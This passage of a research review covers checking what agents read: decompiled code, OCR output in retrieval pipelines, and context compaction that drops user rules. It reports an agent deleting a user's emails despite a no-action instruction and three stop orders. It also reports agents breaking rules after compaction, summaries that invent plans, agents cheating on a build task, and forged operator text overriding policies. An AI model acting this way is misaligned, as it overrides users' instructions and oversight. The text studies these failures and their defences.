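Liu, Raff and Micinski also tested 287 functions with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, using inputs known to trigger them. LLM4Decompile did better here than on the GitHub functions. With Ghidra, 30% of the functions compiled and 27% matched; with LLM4Decompile, 64% compiled and 38% matched. Ghidra's output often failed to compile because these functions use many types specific to their projects.

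Of the 183 functions that compiled after LLM4Decompile's rewriting, 25 no longer crashed on an input that crashed the original. This happened in none of the functions compiled from Ghidra's output, and in 11 of 66 functions when GLM-5.2 worked from assembly language.

A vulnerability may depend on the size of a type, a particular constant or a missing check. If a model changes the type or adds the check when rewriting a decompiled function, the rewritten function may be safe even though the original is not. An agent that reads only the rewrite could describe it accurately and still wrongly report that the program has no vulnerability. More testing of the rewritten function would not reveal the mistake unless the agent also ran the original.

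### From single functions to whole programs

The results look much worse when every function in a program has to work. Liu, Huang and colleagues wrote 240 small functions, grouped them into eight source files and compiled each file in 80 ways to make 640 programs. They ran five traditional decompilers on every program. A language model then had up to 50 rounds to fix compiler errors, and the researchers compared the rebuilt program with the original.

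With GLM-4.7 doing the repairs, 1,945 of the 3,200 decompiled programs compiled and linked. Only 24 of these printed exactly the same output as the original, and another 305 reproduced part of it. IDA, which includes the Hex-Rays decompiler, did best. Of its 445 rebuilt programs, 15 reproduced the output exactly and 117 reproduced part of it.

These figures are consistent with the high match rates for Ghidra and Hex-Rays on GitHub functions. The programs here average about 30 functions, and one error can prevent an exact match. If 30 functions each had an independent 95% chance of working, all of them would work only 21% of the time. The repairs can also introduce errors, since a model can make the code compile by choosing the wrong type. In a sample of 60 failures, wrong types were the most common cause.

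The choice of decompiler mattered more than the choice of repair model. With the same repair model, replacing the decompiler RetDec with IDA raised the share of programs that reproduced any of the original output from 1.1% to 22.3%. With IDA, replacing the weakest repair model with the strongest raised that share from 13.9% to 22.3%. This fits the data processing inequality, because a repair model cannot recover information that is missing from the decompiler's output.

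Readability was a poor guide to whether decompiled code reproduced the original program's output. Decompiled code from programs built with two common compilers, GCC and Clang, received nearly the same readability scores, but 26.5% of the Clang programs reproduced at least part of the original output, compared with 10.2% of the GCC programs.

### Taking the decompiler away from an agent

Decompiled code can mislead an agent even if the agent never recompiles it. *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection* (Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues, December 2025) tested how much agents depend on decompiled code. The test used 24 challenges from hacking competitions, each of which requires finding the secret input a program accepts. Claude Code and Codex had up to three attempts at each challenge with a decompiler and up to three without one.

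Claude Code solved 15 challenges with the decompiler and 17 without it, while Codex solved 14 either way. Only four results differed between the two setups. Without the decompiler, Claude Code solved two more challenges, while Codex solved one more but failed one it had solved with the decompiler.

The effect was small partly because the agents did not rely much on the decompiler when they had it. They used a disassembler on all 24 challenges and sometimes never opened the decompiler. When they did open it, they mostly used it to get an overview or find where functions and strings appeared. They usually read the assembly for details.

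One of the challenges that Claude Code solved only when it had no decompiler contained a decoy function. In the decompiled code, the program appeared to call this function to check the input, but it never ran the function. Several agents analysed the decoy and worked out an input that would have satisfied it. Their analysis could be correct line by line and still not give the input that the program accepted. Claude Code solved the challenge in 11 minutes from the assembly language.

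In the other case, the program used C++ error handling to run a small custom machine. Following it required keeping track of registers and the stack, a region of memory for temporary values. The decompiled code did not show these details, and Claude Code succeeded only when it worked directly from the program's instructions.

Nishizaka and colleagues use the term "over-trust in observations" for an agent's habit of treating tool output, or its own earlier guesses, as fact without enough checking. When later evidence conflicted with an early clue, the agents tended to explain the conflict away. In one challenge, a program used the structure of one encryption method but included constants associated with others. In several runs, the agent identified the wrong method from the constants and kept working on that basis.

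Removing the decompiler did not stop this habit. Neither Claude Code nor Codex solved the encryption challenge with or without the decompiler. On the decoy challenge, the researchers recorded over-trust by Codex when it had no decompiler. They attributed the failures in runs with the decompiler to losing track of earlier evidence and sticking with a bad plan.

The experiment is too small to show that agents work better without a decompiler. An agent that solves a challenge half the time will fail three attempts in a row one time in eight, so chance could explain a few changed outcomes. The programs were also small, and many contained deliberate obstacles to analysis. In a large program, an agent may need decompiled code to find the part worth reading. The agents ran on models from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

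In these challenges, an agent can also test its proposed answer by running the program and seeing whether the program accepts it, which would quickly expose a solution based on a decoy. Most investigations lack such a test. For example, an agent can't confirm that a program never steals passwords by running it once.

### People working with language models

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues studied 24 novices and 24 experts who analysed two programs in IDA. Each person had a language model's help with only one program, chosen at random. The model could summarise functions, suggest names, look for vulnerabilities and answer questions. The researchers scored each person's written explanation out of eight and divided the score by the time taken.

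With the model's help, novices' scores per minute rose by about 98%, to a level statistically indistinguishable from the experts'. The experts' rate did not change significantly, and some lost time on nonexistent vulnerabilities reported by the model.

Experts with a model also added more names, comments and types to the decompiled code, an average of 84 compared with 54 without one, and novices added 67 compared with 41. Participants who added more by hand tended to understand the program better, but the number added directly by the model was not linked to understanding. People who already understand a program may find it easier to name things, so this does not show that adding names by hand improves understanding. The count of the model's direct additions also leaves out cases where someone read its answer and then wrote a better name.

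The models were most useful for recognising standard algorithms, naming 85% of these functions correctly, compared with 66% for people. On other functions, the models averaged 57% and people 65%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Familiarity can also mislead a model, as it misled the agents in the encryption challenge.

Basque and colleagues ran the study in 2024 and 2025 with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its results probably understate what current models can do. Participants also had only the code and could not run either program, so they could not directly test a convincing explanation against what the program did.

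## Checking text read from page images

The only full check on text from a scanned page is to compare it with the page, whereas a tester can run decompiled code to see whether it works. An agent answering questions about documents may receive only part of the text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software splits documents into short passages, searches for those most relevant to a question, and gives only those to the model that writes the answer. An OCR error can keep the search from finding the right passage, or, if the search does find it, the error can reach the model as part of that passage.

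### From page image to answer

The *MonkeyOCR v1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes the traditional OCR pipeline, in which a separate model handles each step. A layout model divides the page into regions such as paragraphs, tables and formulas. Detection models find the exact position of each piece of text, and recognition models convert it into characters. The last step puts the pieces in reading order.

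If the layout model misses or misclassifies a region, later steps have difficulty recovering, according to the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026). In one test in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the pipeline system MinerU treated each whole page as a single box and scored below 10% on ordinary English text.

Smaller errors in position can also change how text is read. In *PP-OCRv6*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cropped the same text with narrower and wider margins. Their new recognition model gave the same reading at every margin for 75% of samples, compared with 55% for its predecessor.

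A recognition model may also confuse similar characters, such as 0 and O. If it does this in a part number, a search for the correct number may miss the passage. Reading-order errors leave every character correct but join the wrong sentences, for example by reading straight across two columns. *SEA-Vision* (2026) found that newspapers and magazines cause more of these errors than single-column books and slides.

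The meaning of a table or formula depends on where its parts are placed. *DOCR-Inspector* (2025) lists flattened formula layout as a distinct type of error. If a system doesn't record how far a fraction bar extends, (*a* + *b*)/*c* can become *a* + *b*/*c*. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) found similar faults on clean pages. One system turned a subscript *t* in an actuarial formula into a division by *t*. Another dropped the label "Social" and its 25% weight from a set of company ratings but kept the neighbouring labels and all three scores.

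Splitting the text into passages can make OCR errors worse. If a table runs over a page break and the OCR system outputs two tables, the second may end up in a passage with no column headings. A search for a heading then finds only the first table, and the model may give a total that leaves out the second.

### What the character error rate measures

The usual measure of OCR quality is the character error rate (CER). Software finds the smallest number of edits that would turn the OCR text into a correct transcription, then calculates

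CER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

where *S* is the number of wrong characters, *D* the number missing, *I* the number added and *N* the number of characters in the correct transcription.

Suppose an invoice has 2,000 characters and the OCR system makes one error, reading the total, 81,400, as 31,400. The character error rate (CER) is 1/2,000, or 0.05%, but any answer that relies on the total will be wrong. Suppose a second system reads the total correctly but misses 40 full stops. Its CER is 40 times higher, at 2%, but its text is much more useful to an agent checking payments.

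Average CER can also mislead, because a model can add any number of characters and push the CER above 100%. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) found 49 lines of Arabic in which one model got stuck repeating text, with an average CER of 6,894%. A median is less sensitive to such cases, but it can also hide them.

### How much OCR errors cost an agent

*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; ICCV 2025) introduced OHRBench, a benchmark of 8,561 page images from seven fields, including law, finance and textbooks, with 8,498 questions about them. The researchers ran the same retrieval and answering steps on a checked transcription and on the output of several OCR systems.

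| Source of the text | Edit distance | Retrieval | Answer from the right page | Answer after retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked transcription | – | 70.0 | 43.9 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.18 | 59.2 | 37.5 | 31.1 |
| MinerU | 0.24 | 50.1 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| Marker | 0.28 | 56.6 | 35.9 | 29.5 |

Edit distance is similar to CER, and lower is better. The retrieval score measures how much of the needed evidence appeared in the retrieved passages, and the answer scores measure how closely the wording matched the correct answer. With the best OCR system, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the retrieval score was 15% lower and the final answer score 14% lower than with the checked transcription. Marker had a worse edit distance than MinerU but a higher retrieval score.

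The researchers also altered the text by adding semantic noise (recognition errors that change the content) and formatting noise (differences such as extra spaces, bold markers, or a table in HTML instead of Markdown). Severe semantic noise cut most retrieval and answer scores by nearly half. Formatting noise mainly affected questions about tables, formulas and charts, where it lowered retrieval scores by at most 12.7% and answer scores by at most 9.1%.

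A larger answering model coped better with formatting noise than with semantic noise. The data processing inequality would suggest this, since an awkwardly formatted table still contains its figures, but a misread figure may be impossible to recover. The main comparison used answering models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, which scored poorly even with the checked transcription, so the size of the loss may be different for current agents.

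*When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, Wangdexian and colleagues, ACL 2026) introduces a benchmark of 570 business and historical documents in 11 difficult categories, such as very long receipts, watermarked pages and tables that cross pages. PaddleOCR-VL had the best overall score of the ten systems tested, 78.2, compared with its 92.9 on an established benchmark.

Sun and colleagues conclude that structural errors can cause substantial retrieval failures even when CER is low. Their breakdown by document type also supports this, though it uses an overall OCR score instead of CER. The table shows how many percentage points lower the retrieval and answer scores were with PaddleOCR-VL's text than with a correct transcription.

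| Document type | OCR score | Retrieval | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several columns | 84.4 | −19.6 | −32.0 |
| Formatting that carries meaning | 84.3 | −10.6 | −41.2 |
| Tables across pages | 50.3 | −11.1 | −22.0 |

The tables had by far the lowest OCR score but caused the smallest loss of correct answers. On documents with meaningful formatting, retrieval often found the right passage, but the passage had lost the formatting the question asked about. The researchers wrote these questions by hand to refer to underlined, bold or red text, so some loss was inevitable. The result shows a risk for questions about formatting more than it shows how often ordinary questions fail.

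In a contract from the same study, someone had struck out the original 90-day deadline and $5,000 daily penalty and replaced them with 60 days and $2,000. The OCR system read every character correctly but dropped the strikethrough, leaving "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". The answering model attributed the conflicting figures to drafting errors. The text would have been the same if 60 days and $2,000 had been struck out instead, so no one can tell from it which deadline applies.

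### Why a model may replace what is on the page

Many newer OCR systems are vision-language models (VLMs), which take both images and text as input. A traditional recognition model estimates which characters appear in successive strips of a line image. A VLM instead writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on both the image and the text it has already written.

An idealised formula shows how these two influences combine. For a candidate word *w*,

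*P*(*w* | image, earlier text) ∝ *P*(image | *w*) × *P*(*w* | earlier text)

The first factor on the right is how well the word fits the pixels, and the second is how likely the word is in that sentence. Suppose a letter contains the misspelling "recieved". This spelling fits the pixels 20 times better than "received", but "received" is 1,000 times more likely in ordinary English. Combining the two factors gives odds of 50 to 1 in favour of "received", which is not on the page. These figures are invented, and a VLM does not calculate the two factors separately, but the example shows how a model can change a clearly printed word.

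The result is invented content that looks like a correct reading, and standard tests may not detect it. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks were not designed to test whether models copy faulty text or silently correct it.

### Tests with unlikely text

Researchers can test whether a system is reading or guessing by giving it text that a language model would not expect. Liang and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-OCR, a VLM that compresses a page image into a small number of tokens before reading it. They made two altered versions of 112 pages of English, one with key words replaced by absurd ones and one with all the text replaced by random letters. The table shows the percentage of text that each system read correctly. Tiny mode compresses the image most and Base mode least.

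| Text on the page | DeepSeek-OCR, Tiny | Small | Base | PaddleOCR-v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 88.0 | 95.2 | 97.9 | 94.4 |
| Absurd words | 76.8 | 91.6 | 97.3 | not tested |
| Random letters | 19.8 | 42.1 | 61.7 | 89.5 |

In one sentence, the researchers changed "Speaker" to "Squeaker" and "repeated" to "rebound", but DeepSeek-OCR returned "Square" and "rebroadcast". Absurd words made little difference in Base mode, which suggests that a model relies less on expectation when the image is more detailed. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional pipeline, lost only about five points on random letters.

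The problem is probably smaller in normal documents than in the random-letter test, because normal documents rarely contain whole pages of nonsense. VLMs may also misread unfamiliar letter sequences for reasons other than a bias toward likely words.

Karamolegkou and colleagues ran a similar test on ancient Greek. They printed pages with the words or letters rearranged and scored each system against the rearranged text. Changing the word order raised the median character error rate by at most 0.62 percentage points. Scrambling the letters raised it by 12.6 to 42.5 points for five vision-language models, compared with 2.8 and 6.1 points for two traditional systems. The results for Arabic followed the same pattern.

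They also measured how much the image contributed to each token *t* that a model wrote:

gain(*t*) = log *P*(*t* | image, prompt) − log *P*(*t* | prompt)

A gain near zero means the model would have given the token about the same probability without the page image. When the VLM olmOCR replaced a Greek word with a different one, its median gain was 0.17, compared with 1.40 for small errors such as a wrong accent. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, with 1.97 for replaced words and 1.30 for small errors. So some wrong words come from misreading the image rather than ignoring it.

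This may help explain why the researchers found no general fix. One method, M3ID, favours tokens that become more likely when the model is given the image. It lowered the median character error rate of two Qwen models on Greek by 1.1 and 1.7 points, but raised it on Arabic by 7.8 and 2.9. Having a language model correct the OCR text without access to the image improved the output of four of seven systems on Greek, but worsened that of six of seven on Arabic.

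Baidu tested PP-OCRv6, its small traditional system, against VLMs on images containing misspellings and repeated characters. PP-OCRv6's output contained no invented text for 93.2% of the images, compared with 85.0% for Kimi-K2.6, 80.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. Baidu built the benchmark and chose images that suit its argument, so the exact gap deserves caution, but the direction agrees with the other two studies. Even PP-OCRv6 uses some knowledge of language, because its training includes a second branch that acts as a language model, although the finished system runs without that branch.

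### Where context helps

Expectations about language also help VLMs read damaged pages. If a smudge makes two words equally plausible from the pixels alone, a VLM can use the rest of the sentence to choose between them, usually correctly. *HPD-Parsing* (2026), by the developers of a system that reads with the whole page in view, gives examples where context distinguishes a zero from a capital O and compensates for a badly drawn text box.

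*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared VLMs with traditional systems on 175 page images, most of them typewritten, from poor microfilm in an archive from Uruguay's military dictatorship. The best VLM, Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode, had a median CER of 1.7%, while the best traditional system, DocTR, had 5.7%. Their median word error rates were 5.0% and 25.2%. But Qwen's average CER was higher, at 11.2% compared with 10.2% for DocTR, because Qwen occasionally failed badly on a page.

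The VLMs also made errors that are serious in a human-rights archive. They added people to lists of names and replaced one person or country with another, often where the print was easy to read. On a patch with no readable text, most of the VLMs shown wrote plausible words, which differed between models. Models that accept free-form instructions had been prompted to mark unreadable text as "[ilegible]". Gardella and colleagues give examples but do not count how often each error occurred, so their study cannot show whether these errors outweigh the gain in accuracy.

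Context helps most with predictable words and little with surnames, account numbers or amounts of money, which are often what an agent needs from a document. Whether a model should correct spelling depends on the task, and *State-Conditioned Visual Evidence Retrieval for Fine-Grained Perception in Document Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats this as an open question. Corrected spelling can make an archive easier to search, but an investigator comparing two typed letters may need the original mistakes.

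### Which errors only the image reveals

A reader can spot some OCR errors without seeing the page. Repeated phrases, stray HTML tags and Latin letters in the middle of an Arabic line are obvious, and a program can search for them. Broken words are fairly easy to find with a dictionary. Some errors leave the text inconsistent, such as a page with three scores but only two labels, or an invoice whose items do not add up to the total.

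Other errors leave no sign in the text and can be found only by checking it against the image. They include a wrong digit in a figure that appears only once, an extra name in a list, a misspelling that the system corrected, a missing strikethrough, and a paragraph that the system skipped between two complete ones. When VLMs misread a word, they seem more likely than traditional systems to produce another real word, which is harder to notice. In the Greek test on real scans, 27% of the VLMs' misread words were real words, compared with 17% and 21% for the two traditional systems. In Arabic, the figure was 45% for the VLMs, compared with 22% and 34%.

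An agent that reads a page with a VLM can also run a traditional OCR system and examine the image wherever the two readings differ, for example on a name. Gardella and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of system may fail in different places, although they did not test a combination. Agreement is less informative, because a smudge can mislead both systems and both may omit formatting.

The agent also needs the text's position so it can look at the right place, but plain Markdown leaves positions out. A traditional detector is a good source for them. On Baidu's own benchmark, PP-OCRv6 scored 86.2% for locating text, while the best VLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 46.8%.

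Giving the model the image does not guarantee a better answer. When Sun and colleagues replaced the retrieved text with images of the same pages, GPT-5's average accuracy fell from 73.5% to 52.9%. Accuracy rose only for documents with meaningful formatting, from 40.3% to 51.6%. An agent that reads the image is also using a VLM, which likewise tends to produce likely text. The DeepSeek-OCR results suggest giving the agent a sharp, enlarged crop of the disputed words instead of a compressed image of the whole page.

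## Checking what a summary keeps

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted hundreds of emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta. Yue had asked the agent, an open-source assistant called OpenClaw, to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". In her account, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, this had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. Yue told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, but it kept running commands. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), she had to intervene physically.

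Yue herself gave compaction as the explanation, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes it to her. She was not sure of the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something. A lost instruction also does not explain why the agent ignored the later orders to stop.

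In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction can cause this kind of failure. Their agent, running gpt-oss-120b, had tools to list, read and delete emails and an instruction not to act until told. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary. A scripted message then asked the agent to continue, without authorising any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30.

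The summary dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). When the summary kept the instruction, the agent deleted emails in 2 of 25 sessions (8%). Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The summary could also change the task. In one published example, a request for suggestions became a task of deleting promotional emails and spam. Such changes may be why repeating the instruction did not prevent every deletion.

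### From the full history to the summary

Compaction starts when the history *H* fills a set share α of the context window. If ℓ(*H*) is the length of the history in tokens and *L* is the size of the window, the condition is

ℓ(*H*) ≥ α*L*

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that harnesses usually set α, the fraction of the context window at which compaction starts, at 0.90 to 0.95. With a 200,000-token window, compaction would start at 180,000 to 190,000 tokens.

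The harness next prompts a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarise the history. With a typical prompt, in *RECAP* (2026), the model has to write a handoff to another agent, covering progress, decisions, constraints, remaining steps and any data needed to continue. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 such prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps, so a summary is partly a plan as well as a record.

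Some harnesses shorten the history without summarising it. The testing framework described in UK AISI's *Compaction* can clear old tool results or trim the history to a percentage of its length.

What the agent sees after a summary depends on the harness. In *RECAP*, the agent receives the original task prompt, the summary and its own most recent step. OpenCode, the coding harness that Salle and colleagues used, keeps the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and adds the summary, but drops the user's first message. Any rule in that message is lost unless the summary repeats it. The next summary is made from this one and whatever followed it, so a lost rule stays lost unless someone states it again.

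An agent cannot tell by reading a summary that something was left out. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary. Suppose one user asks an agent to delete promotional emails, and another user asks a second agent to do the same but to show the list first. If both histories become "Task: delete promotional emails", the second agent has no reason to suspect that its user asked to see the list.

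Asking a model a direct question can reveal what a summary has lost. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), researchers gave Claude 2,000 facts about drugs, compressed them to about 1/37 of their length and tested it on 20 of them. The model answered 40% of the questions correctly and said the information was gone for the other 60%. But nobody asks an agent that is about to delete an email whether the user has forbidden it, so a missing instruction can go unnoticed.

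### What agents do when the rule is gone

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. Each test session begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent does enough other work to trigger compaction, then receives a request that would break the rule. A program checks the agent's tool call, for example by looking for an outside address among the recipients. Chen tested every combination of seven models, nine rules and seven conditions three times, for a total of 1,323 sessions.

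No model broke a rule while the full history was in context. After the history was replaced with a summary once, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When sessions never contained the rule, the models did what it would have forbidden in 47% of them.

For five of the models, a language-model judge checked whether each summary still contained the rule. The comparison includes sessions from a test in which Chen found that an outsider's text can bias what a summary drops. The models broke the rule in 0% of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it and 38% of the 315 where it did not. A keyword search covering all seven models gave similar figures, 1% and 43%.

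This split helps show whether agents broke the rule because the summary dropped it or because they paid too little attention to it. Inattentive agents would sometimes break the rule even when the summary kept it, and that never happened in the judged sessions. The split alone is not proof, because models that write good summaries might also be more careful agents. Chen therefore tested a summary that lacked the rule, and GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back and changed nothing else, the rate fell to 0%, so the missing rule was the cause. GLM-5.1 also never broke the rule with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, although inattention may matter more in much longer histories.

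Chen also had models continue from each other's summaries, with 15 sessions for each pair. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of sessions with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke them in 93% of sessions with its own summaries and 13% with GLM-5.1's. Changing only the model that writes the summaries may therefore change how well an agent follows rules.

The effect of compaction depended heavily on the rule:

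| Rule | Rise in violations (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 |
| Do not email outside the company | 62 |
| Send status reports through the approved channel | 43 |
| Do not spend more than $100 | 43 |
| Run database commands only in the approved region | 33 |
| Do not delete production data | 14 |
| Do not read private SSH keys | 10 |
| Do not disclose social security numbers | 0 |
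| Do not disable audit logging | 0 |

The average rise was 50 points for the five organisational rules at the top and 6 for the four safety norms below them. Models learn in training to refuse requests such as disclosing a social security number, so they often refuse even without the rule. They cannot learn from training that one particular company writes its emails only in English. The result shows that losing a safety norm matters less when the model has another source for the answer, not that summaries keep safety norms more reliably.

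The effect of compaction also depends on where the rule is stored. In a test with three models and the five organisational rules, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. It raised the violation rate by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction and by 33 points when it came from a tool.

Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for agents in general. As the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%.

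### How many instructions survive

Besides the inbox test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different instructions into long histories of chats, tool use and online research. The summaries and other shortened versions kept 17% of the instructions on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst. Instructions near the end of the history generally survived more often than those at the start.

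Some of this loss may be reasonable. The researchers made each chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations, and a summarizer could treat an instruction from the first one as no longer relevant. But retention was also low in a more natural test, where no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 instructions from software issues that coding agents had worked on.

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, 2026) compressed 20 sets of the files that developers write to instruct coding agents, using Sonnet 4.6 and the prompt behind Claude Code's compact command. The prompt told the model to keep every safety rule word for word, but one round, with a target of half the length, kept 53% of the safety rules, and five rounds kept 10%. The researchers cut off any output beyond the length limit before counting, so part of the loss may come from the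 cut.

### Why task scores can stay the same

Salle and colleagues found little sign that losing this much in summaries hurts performance on three benchmarks of long tasks, in which agents reproduce research papers, rebuild existing programs or train small language models. They varied the point at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, even though GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run when compaction began at 160,000 tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on research papers when compaction began at 160,000 tokens, compared with about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or later. Scores on the model-training benchmark varied too much to show whether earlier compaction lowered them.

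The summaries still lost rules. When rebuilding a program, the agent must not copy the original, must not use the internet and must write its own implementation. On average, summaries lacked 0.92 of these three rules after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth, although the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.4's summaries lacked 1.76 rules on average, with no measurable effect on its score.

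Both results can hold because the tests check only whether the program works, not whether the agent followed the rules. An agent that forgets what it has built can reread its files, but no file contains the ban on using the internet, so the agent cannot recover that rule. The program may pass the tests whether or not the agent used the internet.

The same pattern appears in real sessions between users and coding agents. Salle and colleagues examined 269 instructions from 44 sessions. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The study does not show that losing a rule leads to cheating, because the agents that cheated in the program-building task had started cheating before the first compaction.

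Compaction harms a task more when progress exists only in the context. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. Partway through each task, they replaced the history with a summary about a tenth as long and let the agent continue. The agent completed 56.7% of the tasks on average across summaries from twelve models, and 68.5% with the best summaries, which came from Claude Opus 5.

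The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, by how far the agent had got when compaction happened.

| Progress before compaction | Web search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, with files but no summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 |
| 50% | 42.6 | 72.7 | 58.1 |
| 75% | 34.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 |

A search agent keeps its findings in the conversation, so it has more findings to lose as the search goes on. A coding agent has more of its work in files late in a task. Without a summary, it completed 71.9% of tasks when it continued from the files it had at the 75% point, compared with 15.6% when it started from the original files.

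The conditions were also harsher than in the study by Salle and colleagues. Here, the agent had only as many steps left as its earlier successful run had used, so repeating a lost search could make it fail. The agents in the other study had 6 to 10 hours and no such step limit.

### Plans that the summarizer adds

A summary can also contain invented content. Min and Chen examined 667 summaries that OpenClaw's summarizer wrote while agents did everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as sending messages. They checked whether each entry had support in a tool result or an earlier summary. Of the entries recording names, numbers and other exact identifiers, 3.4% were unsupported, compared with 67.7% of the entries listing work still to do. Some of the entries about remaining work may restate the user's request, which Min and Chen did not count as support.

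In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent caused the failure by carrying out a specific entry in the summary, and only 4 of those entries had support. In one task, a user asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the film list, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including some the friend had not asked for. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a related fault, in which summaries recorded partial output from timed-out commands as confirmed results.

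To address this, Min and Chen have a second model score how well each entry is supported and delete those that score too low. This raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%, depending on the model and benchmark. Their harness always keeps the user's original request. In a harness that discards it, the filter might delete the only remaining copy of a user's rule, because the rule came from the user and not from a tool.

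### Keeping rules out of the summary

Chen's remedy is to pin the rules. The harness stores each rule word for word, exempts it from compaction and puts it back into the context afterwards. Pinning took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. It did not make the agents overcautious. In a separate test with three models, they completed 99% of permitted requests with pinning, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history.

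Pinning is weaker when a later message appears to cancel the rule. Violations rose to 17% when recent text was made to look like an operator message replacing the policy. Adding a note that conversation and tool results could not override the rule reduced this to 10%. The model cannot reliably tell a real update from a forged one when both arrive as text in its context, so Chen recommends a separate trusted channel for the operator. Someone also has to identify the rule before the harness can pin it.

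Wang and colleagues automate that step with a separate constraint extractor. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message and adds any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness attaches to the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the instructions. With the list attached, models chose the permitted action in 93% to 96% of test questions, up from about 54% with the summary alone. Each question had two options, so 54% is close to guessing. Because the extractor reads only user messages, it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent opened. An agent can also break a rule that is in its context, as the inbox test showed.

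Zerhoudi and colleagues classify every line of an agent's instructions, keep the safety rules and procedures unchanged, and shorten the rest. Their method kept 96% of safety rules over five rounds. If the protected lines exceed the length limit, the method reports a failure instead of dropping some of them.

The 96% counts only rules that the classifier recognised, and classifiers often miss rules written as statements of fact. For example, "the patient is allergic to penicillin" rules out certain prescriptions but isn't phrased as an instruction. GPT-5.4-mini recognised 62% of such rules when asked what type of line each one was, and 90% when asked whether removing the line could make some action unsafe. With the second question, the method preserved the safety information in 95.5% of 200 medical scenarios, compared with 81.0% for a summary by Sonnet 4.6.

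### Comparing a summary with the agent's next steps

Pinning does not protect facts whose importance nobody could have known in advance. For instance, an agent trying to identify a person may have three candidates, and the summary may leave out the right one. In the *Slipstream* tests (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), omissions accounted for about 90% of the failures that compaction caused.

The Slipstream system lets the agent continue with its full history while the summarizer works. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken an average of 2.1 more steps in a web search or 3.7 in a coding task. A judge model checks whether the summary contains the facts that those steps relied on and supports the same plan. If it does not, the system repairs the summary before the agent uses it.

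The check works because the agent has not yet seen the summary. If it were already working from the summary, its next steps would seem consistent with it even if the summary had left out the right candidate.

Slipstream improved success rates in all 12 combinations of model, task and compaction threshold, by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. It also reduced running time by up to 39.7%, because the agent no longer had to wait for the summary. In a coding test, running the summarizer in parallel without the judge saved most of this time but left accuracy about the same, so the accuracy gain came from the judge's check. The tests used models with 9 and 36 billion parameters, and the coding agents compacted at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. The gains may differ for larger models with longer histories.

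The check can reveal that a detail is missing only if the agent needs it soon. In the coding tasks, 12% of errors first appeared after the checking period had ended. An instruction to wait for approval may not matter until the agent is ready to delete something hours later, so rules like this need to be pinned as well.

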